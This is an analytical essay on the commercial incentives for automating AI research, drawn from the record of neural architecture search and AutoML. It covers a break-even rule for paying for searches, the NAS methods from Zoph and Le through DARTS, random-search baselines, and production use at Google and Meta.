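# What the AutoML record says about commercial incentives to automate AI research

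## The AI research loop and how to read incentives from company choices

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes design choices a machine-learning engineer would otherwise make. One branch, neural architecture search (NAS), looks for the structure of a neural network. Another tunes hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate or the batch size. A smaller branch looks for better optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces NAS back to at least the late 1980s, but it drew little attention until 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a version based on reinforcement learning. In the two years before the survey, researchers published more than 1,000 papers on NAS.

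AutoML automates part of the work that AI companies pay researchers to do, and leading developers now say they intend to automate AI research as a whole. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can. AutoML's history helps in judging how much such automation is worth to a company. Companies have been choosing whether to automate smaller parts of research for about ten years, and their products, papers and shutdown notices are a record of those choices.

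### The loop, step by step

The AI research loop is the repeated cycle of choosing a question, designing a change, coding it, running the experiment, judging the result and deciding what to do next. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use four stages, from coming up with ideas to analysing results, and note that the analysis can prompt new ideas and experiments.

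Suppose a company's phone app identifies garden plants from photographs. Its classifier gets nine photographs in ten right, and a researcher notices that many of its mistakes are on seedlings. She wonders whether the network would do better if it kept more of the fine detail. She designs a change, such as two extra layers and a lower learning rate, writes the code, and trains the altered network overnight. In the morning, accuracy on photographs not used in training is up by half a percentage point. She has to judge whether the gain is more than luck and whether it justifies a slower network. Then she decides whether to train a bigger version, drop the idea, or collect more pictures of seedlings instead.

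| Step | What AutoML automates | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Nothing | Notice the seedlings and decide they matter |
| Design a change | NAS picks the layers, tuning picks the learning rate, optimizer search picks the update rule | Set the range of options |
| Code it | The software builds each variant from a template | Write the template |
| Run the experiment | The software launches trials and can stop weak ones early | Supply photographs, labels and compute |
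| Judge the result | The software computes a score | Choose the score and interpret it |
| Decide what to do next | The software picks the next variant to try | Decide whether to ship, stop or ask something else |

AutoML therefore runs a small, fast cycle inside the large, slow one. It may build, train and score hundreds of variants of the plant classifier overnight, but it will not identify seedlings as the problem.

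Surveys of the field describe much the same boundary. In *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020) examined the whole process of applying machine learning in a business. They found that AutoML systems came in only after a data scientist had formulated the prediction task by hand and assembled the data, usually labelling it by hand. Data scientists also summarised the findings mostly by hand. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (2022), a survey of software and its uses in industry, found almost nobody working on automated problem formulation. Owen aptly describes AutoML as full automation of well-defined steps, but somebody has to define those steps first.

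Closing the loop means automating every step of the cycle by which AI systems improve their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) places this stage in the future and reports that Claude, the company's model, still falls well short of people in choosing goals. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three degrees of automation. A person reviews every change ("human in the loop"); software generates the improvement signal while people audit the outcome and control deployment ("human on the loop"); or the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements ("closed loop"). An ordinary AutoML run belongs in the middle category. Chen and colleagues take the objective as given, though, so a system could count as closed on their scale while people still choose its objective. The stricter meaning, with every step automated, is more useful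 for studying incentives, because a company that needs people for even one step can go no faster than those people do.

### What an automated search consists of

Every automated search has three parts, and Elsken and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, gave the names that later work on NAS adopted. The *search space* is the set of candidates the software may consider. The *search strategy* is the method of choosing which candidate to try next. *Performance estimation* is the way of scoring each one. White and colleagues write the basic problem of architecture search as

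$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(x), x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(x) = \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $x$ is one network structure in it, $w$ stands for the network's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error. On the right, training finds the weights that give structure $x$ the lowest error on the training data. On the left, the algorithm searches, within a fixed budget of time or compute, for the structure whose trained version has the lowest error on separate validation data.

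Because of this nesting, the software has to train a structure to learn how good it is, which is why searches could take so much computing. Suppose the plant classifier has ten layers and the researcher allows four options for each. That gives 4<sup>10</sup> candidates, or about a million. If each took an hour to train, a single processor would need about 120 years to try them all. Real search spaces range from a few thousand candidates to more than 10<sup>20</sup>, by White and colleagues' count.

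A search strategy helps by trying only a small part of the space, either picking candidates at random or using the scores so far to guess where better ones lie. Scoring each candidate with less computation also helps. Li and Talwalkar (2018), in *What is neural architecture search?*, estimate that partial training takes about a tenth of the computation of full training, and specialised shortcuts a hundredth to a thousandth. Another common shortcut is the proxy task, a small experiment that stands in for the full-scale one. All these shortcuts risk selecting a candidate that might not come out best in a full evaluation.

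People still supply most of this. They design the search space, and White and colleagues observe that most popular spaces borrow heavily from the best hand-designed networks of their day. A narrow space full of human decisions makes a good network easier to find, but leaves less room for something new than a wide space built from primitive parts, which takes longer to search. Li and Talwalkar conclude that NAS methods "are not fully automated", because their search spaces start from human designs. People also choose the data, the score and the proxy task. They automate only the choice of candidates, using a search method they also select.

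The division is clear in Vizier, Google's commercial tuning service. In the sample request in Google Cloud's instructions, *Create Agent Platform Vizier studies*, the user enters a parameter with a range of −10 to 10, a metric called "y" to maximise, and random search as the algorithm. A person fills in all three parts before the software does anything.

The limiting case is AutoML-Zero, a Google project that dropped hand-designed layers and evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. An accurate algorithm might be as rare as one in 10<sup>12</sup> candidates in that space. Although the search space was almost unrestricted, Real and Liang (2020) still steered the search by building the small image-classification tasks used to score candidates. When they cut the amount of data, evolution found a technique that helps when data is scarce, and when they cut the number of training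 steps, it found one that speeds up learning.

### Four reasons to pay

A company might buy or build such software for four different reasons, and the tool can look the same from outside in every case.

A company that automates machine learning work can sell the tool. Karmaker and colleagues listed Google's AutoML and Amazon Forecast among the commercial systems of 2020, and one aim of such products was to let experts in other fields build models without knowing machine learning. The seller earns fees whether or not its own researchers use the tool.

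A company with many users may want a model that costs less to run. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, compare architecture search to designing an efficient LED bulb on a supercomputer. The maker pays for the simulation once, and every bulb in customers' homes then saves energy. Smaller networks were an early selling point of architecture search. In the image-recognition results that Li and Talwalkar collected, one network found by search performed nearly as well as the best hand-designed network while using about an eighth as many parameters.

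Saving staff time is another incentive to automate tuning, which is repetitive work for highly paid people. Karmaker and colleagues name greater efficiency for data scientists as one of the two main goals of AutoML.

Finally, a company may want to develop its next models sooner or spend less on developing them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. They found that final runs also took a minority of spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax (23%) and Z.ai (12%). A tool that made experiments fewer or quicker would have applied to most of this spending.

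Only the desire for faster research gives a company reason to automate the whole research loop. A company that sells AutoML does well when customers bring their own questions. One that wants to cut its serving costs needs a single good design and can then stop searching. Staff savings can't exceed the wage bill, and routine work is the easiest to automate. The incentive to speed up research has no such limit, because each step that still needs a person delays the next model, and a better model may in turn speed up later research.

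The reasons overlap in practice. Reducing the time researchers spend on tuning saves on staff if the company ends up with a smaller team, and speeds up research if the same team finishes the next model earlier. The tool's price doesn't show which happened, but evidence about who used it, and on which models, sometimes does.

### What counts as adoption, return and abandonment

A company has *adopted* a tool if it used the tool, or a design the tool produced, in a product it shipped or in routine work on its own models. Product documentation or a technical report on a released model can establish this. A research paper alone is not enough, even if the company's own staff wrote it, because laboratories publish plenty of methods they never use.

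The *return* is the gain over the best alternative the company had, minus the cost of the search. Companies seldom publish both figures, so the return is usually hard to check. The Evolved Transformer is an exception. Google researchers searched for a better version of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, using translation as the test. Patterson and colleagues report that the search emitted 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and calculate that using the result in one later model, the chatbot Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times as much. That is a strong return on energy, but it covers only one successful search and leaves out staff time and searches that failed. An earlier estimate of the search's emissions by outsiders was 88 times too high, mainly because they assumed that Google had trained every candidate at full size, when it had used a small proxy task.

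*Abandonment* means that a company stops using or offering a function and doesn't replace it with anything that does the same job by the same method. Renaming a product or moving it to another platform doesn't count. Google Cloud's list of discontinued features includes both moves and abandonments. Google closed its old AutoML Vision and AutoML Tables services in July 2024, but this was a move, because it told users to switch to Vertex AI, its newer machine-learning platform, which had all the same functions. From September 2024, customers who wanted a custom text classifier had to prompt or tune Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, instead of using AutoML Text, and their existing AutoML text models stopped working in June 2025. AutoML Video closed the following month, and Google directed its users to Gemini too. AutoML Text and AutoML Video both count as abandoned because Gemini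 meets the same needs by a different method.

Google also dropped the Vertex name in 2026, a change that THE Journal's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reports as a significant rebranding. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform notebook tutorials* still include lessons on training AutoML models for tables and for images, so the new name alone doesn't show that Google discontinued AutoML.

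A company that stops writing about a tool is harder to classify, because it may have dropped the tool or may have come to regard it as a trade secret. As Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders can observe work inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish. Without a shutdown notice or a statement from someone who worked there, the case should be recorded as "unknown".

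### A break-even rule

Whether a search is worth paying for comes down to a comparison of what the company can expect to gain with what it gives up. Automation pays when

**p × (a × g × V + R) > S + E + O**

where

- p is the chance that the gain survives at full scale;
- a is the share of the gain that the company keeps;
- g is the fraction of spending that the improvement saves;
- V is the spending it affects, on training and running the present model;
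- R is the value of faster research, meaning what the company gains because later models arrive sooner or cost less to develop;
- S is the search cost, the compute spent on trying candidates;
- E is the cost of the staff who set up and supervise the search;
- O is the net return on the best other use of the same people and machines.

Economists call the role of V cost spreading. Matt Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives* gives the example of a process that takes $1 off the cost of making each car. The process is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars, and $1 million to a firm that expects to sell a million. Cohen and Klepper (1996) built a model on the same logic in *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries*. They reasoned that better processes are harder to sell on their own than better products, so a firm's return on a better process depends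 more on its own output.

Optimistic forecasts tend to go wrong on the terms p and g. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tested ten carefully tuned optimizers on language models of several sizes. The best family trained a model of 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual hand-designed optimizer, but a model of 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. g therefore fell from 29% to 9%, so a company that trusted the small experiment would have expected three times the saving it got. Research by AI agents has the same problem. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety and a scoring method chosen by people. The agents recovered 97% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

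The value of a falls when competition forces a company to pass its savings on in lower prices, which is more likely once rivals can copy the design. Google, for example, released the Evolved Transformer for anyone to use. O matters because the processors that run a search could be training a larger model instead. It is net of the cost of those processors, so the rule doesn't count that cost twice.

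An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose a search uses $1 million of compute and would save 2%. Staff cost $300,000, and the best other use of the resources would net $200,000, so the total cost is $1.5 million. The saving has an even chance of holding at full scale, the company keeps all of it, and R is zero for now. One company expects to spend $5 million on its model over the model's lifetime, and another expects to spend $1 billion.

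| Invented example | $5 million model | $1 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Saving if the gain survives | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Expected saving, at even odds | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Total cost | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected result | Loss of $1.45 million | Gain of $8.5 million |
| Smallest R that would justify the search | $2.9 million | Zero |

With these figures, a search breaks even at $150 million of lifetime spending. A company far above that level should pay for the search even if it doesn't value faster research, so an observer can learn almost nothing about R from the purchase. The biggest developers are now far above it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 2% of that is $1 billion.

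Below the line, purchases are more informative. If the company with the $5 million model goes ahead and has calculated correctly, it must value faster research at $2.9 million or more, unless it has some other motive, such as a product to sell. A refusal is harder to interpret. Either choice depends on both R and the company's estimate of p, so a refusal could mean that R is small or that the managers doubted the tool. If they put p at one tenth instead of one half, R would have to reach $14.9 million to justify the same search.

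So we can ask whether companies acted as if R were large during ten years of AutoML. A company that did would have paid for searches that cost more than they saved on its current models, and would also have wanted to automate the steps that AutoML left to people.

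## Neural architecture search as a substitute for the model designer

Before 2016, most of the best image classifiers came from people who changed a network's layers by hand, trained the new version and kept the changes that helped. Zoph and Le (2016) automated this work in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Google and others then published what they searched, how many processors they used and what accuracy they got, so this attempt to replace skilled research work with computation is unusually well documented. Its value to a company depends on whether the software found better designs than the staff would have, and on how much of the designing people had done before the search began.

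### The 2016 method

Zoph and Le used a neural network, which they called the controller, to design image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each layer of a classifier compares small patterns, called filters, with each part of the image. The controller generated a description of each classifier as a list of choices, layer by layer: the height and width of the layer's filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers feed into it. For each choice, the controller gave every option a probability, drew one, and used it as an input to the next choice.

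The search repeats four steps:

1. The controller draws a complete description.
2. The software builds that classifier and trains it with 50 passes through 45,000 photographs.
3. The software measures the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs and turns it into a reward.
4. The software adjusts the controller's weights so that the choices in successful classifiers become more likely.

The reward is the highest accuracy in the last five passes, cubed. Cubing stretches the differences at the top, so that accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. For a batch of $m$ classifiers, the controller's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

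$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the controller's $T$ choices, $R_k$ is the reward of classifier $k$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. When a classifier beats the average, $R_k-b$ is positive and the update makes all of its choices more likely, including any bad ones. When it falls below the average, the update makes them all less likely. Errors in judging individual choices average out only over a great many classifiers.

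Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%. Two versions of DenseNet, a hand-designed network, scored 3.74% and 3.46%. The search roughly matched good human designers, but people had decided where to put the two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and had made the controller plan layers in blocks of three.

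The result for text was clearer. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of the language models of the time. The cell lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 66.0 to 62.4 on the Penn Treebank benchmark. Zoph and Le added the cell to TensorFlow, Google's free software library.

Later accounts differ on how long the image search took. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days, while White and colleagues give two weeks. The search used 800 GPUs, so it took between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days, or 31 to 61 years on a single GPU.

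### Cheaper searches

Zoph, Vasudevan and their colleagues reduced the computation by searching for the design of a *cell*, a group of a few operations, instead of a full network. The full network stacked many copies of the cells, each with its own weights. Their controller designed two kinds of cell, one that keeps the image at the same size and one that halves its height and width. Each cell had five blocks. For every block, the controller picked two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way of combining the results, which makes 50 choices across the two cells. People picked the 13 available operations by how common they were in published networks and decided how many cells to stack.

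Because a cell doesn't depend on the size of the image, the researchers could search on CIFAR-10 and reuse the best cell on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The search took four days on 500 GPUs. The resulting network, NASNet, was the best early evidence that a search could outdo human designers. It classified 82.7% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published hand-designed network, and used 28% less computation. An unpublished hand-designed network had reached the same accuracy.

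Evolution can search the same space without a controller. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used it to find AmoebaNet, starting with a population of 100 random designs. In each round the software picked 25 designs at random and copied the most accurate one with a small change, such as a different operation or a rewired connection. It trained the copy, added it to the population and removed the oldest member. Evolutionary methods often remove the worst member instead, but then a design that scored well through luck in training could stay for the whole experiment. With removal by age, a design lasts only if its copies keep scoring well when retrained.

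Evolution reached good designs sooner than reinforcement learning and ended at about the same accuracy, but the search still used 450 GPUs for about seven days. The evolved design, AmoebaNet, later set an ImageNet record of 83.9%, mainly because the researchers enlarged it to 469 million parameters. At NASNet's size, it scored 82.8%, 0.1 percentage points more than NASNet.

Both searches trained thousands of networks, recorded their accuracy and discarded the trained weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps the weights. ENAS maintains one large network that contains every candidate, so candidates with an operation in common use the same weights for it. The software alternates between training the shared weights for one pass through the data, on designs that the controller draws, and freezing those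 weights to train the controller. The frozen weights let the software score each design without training it. At the end, the software retrains the best candidate from scratch. The whole search took less than half a day on one GPU.

Sharing weights across candidate designs makes their scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the shared weights are not guaranteed to converge, and that sharing keeps any single design from reaching its best performance.

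Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, also did away with the controller. Instead of drawing one operation for each connection in the cell, DARTS runs all of them and mixes their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal{O}}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

$\mathcal{O}$ is the set of available operations and $\alpha_o$ is an adjustable score for operation $o$. The fraction, called a softmax, turns the scores into shares that add up to one. With three operations scored 2, 1 and 0, the output is a mix of 67% the first operation's result, 24% the second's and 9% the third's. The shares vary smoothly with the scores, so the software can improve the scores by gradient descent, as it does a network's weights. When the search ends, the software keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection and, for an image cell, the two strongest connections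 into each point.

DARTS fits the weights on training data and the scores $\alpha$ on validation data, which gives it the same two-level structure as the basic search problem. Training the weights fully before each score update would take far too long, so DARTS takes a single training step between updates. Separating the data matters. When Liu and colleagues pooled the two datasets and alternated between fitting weights and scores, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than their random baseline.

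The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, lowers the error of nearly any network, so the last column is the fairest comparison. The searches used different GPUs, so their costs are only roughly comparable.

| Design | Search cost (GPU-days) | Parameters | Error | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake, designed by hand | None | 26.2 million | 2.86% | 2.56% |
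| Zoph and Le, before extra filters | 11,200–22,400 | 7.1 million | 4.47% | Not reported |
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 million | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.2 million | 3.34% | 3.12% (retrained by Liu and colleagues) |
| ENAS | 0.45 | 4.6 million | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 4 | 3.3 million | Not reported | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random cells, from the DARTS paper | 4 | 3.2 million | Not reported | 3.29% |

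Between NASNet and DARTS, the compute needed for a search fell 500-fold, while the error rose by about a tenth of a percentage point. By mid-2018 a company no longer needed hundreds of GPUs to run a search, so S in the break-even rule had fallen almost to zero, and the decision to run one depended mostly on the size of the gain.

### How much the search contributed

A search should beat picking at random from the same options. If it doesn't, the credit belongs to the people who chose the options. The early papers made this comparison, but often against a weak random baseline. Liu and colleagues tried 24 random image cells, and Pham and colleagues tried a single random pair of cells.

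In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search on the DARTS search space with about as much computing as their own rerun of DARTS. One version started many random cells with very little training, gave the best quarter four times as much, and repeated the selection. It evaluated more than 700 cells and reached an average error of 3.03%. A second version borrowed weight sharing from ENAS but drew the cells at random. Its error was 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS, which reduced the advantage of DARTS over random search from 0.53 points to 0.09.

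On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights scored a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS. A second run with different random seeds scored 56.5, so chance could determine which method scored better. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight search methods and five sets of photographs. For each pairing they drew eight random designs from the method's own search space, ran the search eight times, and trained all 16 designs in the same way. They scored the method by

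$$RI = 100\times\frac{Acc_m-Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched designs and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. This removes any advantage from a better search space or better training, since both groups share them. In 13 of the 40 pairings the searched designs did worse than the random ones. The results ran from a gain of 2.87% to a loss of 3.44%, and only one method, PDARTS, came out ahead on all five datasets.

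To find out why, Yang and colleagues then fully trained 214 random cells from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. The cells' accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, so a team that picked one at random would, on average, score only about half a percentage point below the best. When they replaced the usual operations with a deliberately poor set, the distribution shifted by just 0.18 points. The way the cells fit together, which people had designed, mattered more than the operations the search was choosing.

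The training recipe mattered even more. The same kind of random cells gained over three points when the researchers added tricks such as cutout and longer training. On CIFAR-10, no search gained more than 0.69 points over random designs.

Differences this small make it hard for a search even to identify the better design. Yang and colleagues trained 32 cells twice, with different random seeds, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the number of stacked cells also changed the ranking, moving some designs by as many as 18 places. DARTS searches with eight cells and builds the final network with 20, so the design that ranks best during the search may not rank best in the final network.

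Despite these results, a search that used thousands of GPU-days probably did add something. Zoph and colleagues found that the best network from their controller beat the best random one by more than a percentage point, though they measured this after only 20 epochs of training. Real and colleagues found that evolved designs still beat random ones after they enlarged and fully trained them. But a company that wanted a good image classifier in 2019 could get most of the benefit by copying the published search space and training recipe and choosing almost any cell.

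Architecture search had therefore replaced less of the designer's job than the accuracy figures suggested. People had settled most of the design when they drew up the search space, and the software made the last and least important choices. AutoML-Zero removed most of those human decisions. Real and Liang report that evolution, starting from empty programs and using data labelled by randomly generated networks, arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent. The result is remarkable, but for a company it was an expensive way to obtain a method that engineers had used for decades.

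*NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) responded to Yang and colleagues' criticism with the subtitle "NAS Evaluation is (Now) Surprisingly Easy". It combines benchmarks that store or predict the accuracy of candidate networks, so a researcher can simulate a whole search on an ordinary processor and compare methods on equal terms. Methods also improved. ProxylessNAS, which searches on the full-size network instead of a small stand-in, reached a 2.08% error on CIFAR-10 after four GPU-days. Li and Talwalkar called it the best of the efficient methods but noted that it used a very different search space, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from searching.

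### Searching for a better Transformer

Developers of language models stood to gain more from architecture search, because they spend so much on training. The Evolved Transformer, which Google researchers found in 2019, matched the original Transformer's quality and was about 1.3 times as fast, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022).

Strubell and colleagues, who were outside Google, estimated that this search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which was 88 times too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* attributes a factor of 18 to their overestimate of the computation in each training step. Google's trials used a smaller Transformer than Strubell and colleagues had assumed, which reduced the computation by a factor of 2.3, and processed 4,096 tokens per step instead of 32,768, which reduced it by another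 factor of eight. The remaining factor of about five comes from the assumption that the search ran on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre. Google's researchers accepted part of the blame, since they had scattered the necessary details across several sections of the original paper.

The correction changes what we can infer from the search about Google's motives. If the search had produced 284 tonnes of emissions, the saving on the chatbot Meena would have been far too small to offset them, and an observer might have concluded that Google put a high value on faster research. In fact, the energy saved on Meena was many times what the search used, so Google had good reason to run the search even if it cared only about its next training bill.

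A second Google search, in 2021, produced Primer, which matched the original Transformer's quality and was 4.2 times as fast. Two small changes account for most of the improvement, as *Primer* (2021) explains. The more effective one concerns the activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer squares the result:

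$$f(x)=\max(0,x)^2$$

The other change adds a small convolution to the attention layers to mix each word's representation with those of its neighbours. A 4.2-fold speed-up would save a company that trains large language models a lot of money, if it held up. But better hardware brought a larger gain. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* reports that the move from general-purpose GPUs to Google's newest machine-learning chips cut energy use 13.7-fold between 2017 and 2021.

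Companies had reason to doubt that gains of this kind would hold up in their own models. By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, yet the most widely used models contained few of them. Narang and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, testing more than 40 changes with the same code and training recipe on a model of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no real improvement. The researchers suggested that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors tried them. The test did not include Primer, which appeared seven months later.

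*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the test with 20 changes proposed since then, in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and reaches the same conclusion. One change made training loss 13% worse. Both tests cover Transformer changes in general, whether people or software proposed them. But a search is especially prone to this problem because it picks whatever scores best in one small setting. A manager who read these results would put p, the chance that a gain survives at full scale, well below one half.

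In ASI-ARCH, a 2025 project, language models proposed new attention layers, wrote the code and analysed the results. They could go beyond a fixed set of design options, but a design that performs best among small models still has to be tested in large ones.

A few components found by automated search are still in use. In 2017, Google researchers used a search to find the activation function Swish, which is now part of the standard layers in Meta's Llama language models and many others. Other researchers had already described the same function in 2016, so the industry might well have adopted it without Google's search. Nvidia used Primer's squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024. Any engineer can copy either function from a paper in a line or two of code. Once Google had published them, its rivals could benefit from architecture search without paying for their own.

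## Where companies kept using architecture search

Searches for accuracy alone had brought small gains, and any rival could copy the results. Speed gave companies a better reason to keep searching, because a faster network costs less to run. The fastest design also depends on the chip that runs it, so a company can't always copy one from a rival's paper.

### Accuracy and speed in one score

NASNet, which beat human designers on accuracy in 2017, was slow on a phone. In tests that Google researchers ran for *MnasNet* (2018), it took 183 milliseconds to classify a photograph on a Pixel phone. MobileNet, a hand-designed network for phones, took 113 milliseconds, although the two need almost the same number of arithmetic operations. Counting operations was therefore a poor way to predict speed, so the researchers had their search software run every candidate on real phones. The software measured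 *latency*, the time the phone takes to give an answer, and combined it with accuracy in a single reward:

$$R(m)=\text{ACC}(m)\times\left(\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right)^{w}$$

Here $m$ is a candidate network, $T$ is the target latency (75 milliseconds), and $w$ is a negative number that sets the penalty for slowness. The researchers had noticed that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about a relative 5%. They chose $w$ so that this trade would leave the reward unchanged, which requires 1.05 × 2<sup>w</sup> = 1 and gives a $w$ of about −0.07.

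The table shows how the reward is calculated for two networks from the search. It uses their final accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the search used accuracy after five passes through the training images.

| | MnasNet-A1 | MnasNet-A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Latency | 78 ms | 103 ms |
| Latency ÷ target | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| That ratio to the power −0.07 | 0.997 | 0.978 |
| Reward | 0.750 | 0.750 |
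| Reward if $w$ were −1 | 0.723 | 0.558 |

The two networks tie because the larger one's extra accuracy almost exactly offsets the penalty for its extra 25 milliseconds. NASNet would score only 0.695. With an exponent of −1, the faster network would win easily. People therefore still decide how much accuracy a millisecond is worth, and the software searches for good designs based on that decision.

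The MnasNet search tried about 8,000 networks in four and a half days on 64 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. One of the resulting networks, MnasNet-A1, ran 1.8 times as fast as an enlarged MobileNetV2, the best hand-designed phone network of the time, and was half a percentage point more accurate. But the search also used MobileNetV2 as its template. The software could add or remove one layer in each block, make the layers a quarter wider or narrower, and choose among a few operations.

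Google developed two widely used families of image networks from this work in 2019. For MobileNetV3, it combined a search of this kind with a second algorithm that trimmed individual layers, and engineers then reworked the slowest parts by hand. For EfficientNet, a search found one small network, and a formula enlarged its depth, width and image size together. That search counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring latency, but operation counts predicted speed poorly on data-centre chips. In *Unlocking the Full Potential of Datacenter ML Accelerators*, Li and Jouppi (2022) describe a successor, EfficientNet-X, which needs about twice as many operations as EfficientNet but runs about twice as fast on TPUs and GPUs because it uses more of the chip's capacity. Google used it in production, where it improved efficiency by up to about 40% in internal vision projects.

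A company that fits a separate network to every phone chip has to tune and debug each one, and *Discovering Multi-Hardware Mobile Models via Architecture Search* (2020) points out that this work grows in proportion to the number of chips. The paper, from Google researchers, proposes searching for one network that runs reasonably well on all of them. A data centre with thousands of identical chips avoids most of the problem.

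### Google's data centres and search ads

Google extended the method to more of its data-centre models with a system called H2O-NAS. *Hyperscale Hardware Optimized Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports performance gains of 22% to 56% and energy savings of 17% to 25%, with the same or better quality. The system covers image networks and recommendation models, and Google runs it in production. In recommendation models, it chooses the widths of layers and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items such as words or products. It keeps the general structure that the engineers designed.

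Google's model for predicting whether someone will click on a search ad has billions of weights and answers well over 100,000 requests a second. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) explains that a traditional search with many rounds of training would not be cost-effective at this size. Google instead used weight sharing, the technique from ENAS, which reduced the number of training runs from the order of a thousand to about one.

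The software again chose only the widths of layers and embeddings. Its reward combined accuracy with a penalty for missing a cost target:

$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+\gamma\left|\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{target}}-1\right|,\qquad \gamma<0$$

The engineers ran several searches with different targets, such as 85%, 90% and 95% of the existing model's cost, and kept the cheapest network that was just as accurate. It took 16% less time per training step. That was a larger saving than the 7% from a change engineers had made by hand, inserting narrow layers between wide ones. But it was much smaller than the 75% cut in training costs from leaving out less useful training examples, using rules that engineers also tuned by hand.

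### Meta's test against its own engineers

Meta uses similar models to predict clicks and purchases. *Rankitect*, a paper by Meta researchers (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), gives four reasons to doubt that published search methods would improve them. Academic tests were small, while Meta's ranking systems serve billions of people. Hundreds to thousands of engineers had spent years improving the production models, so the search had to compete with much stronger models than in a typical paper. Those engineers would keep working during the search and might have a better model before it finished. Finally, the search had to be quick enough to fit Meta's release schedule.

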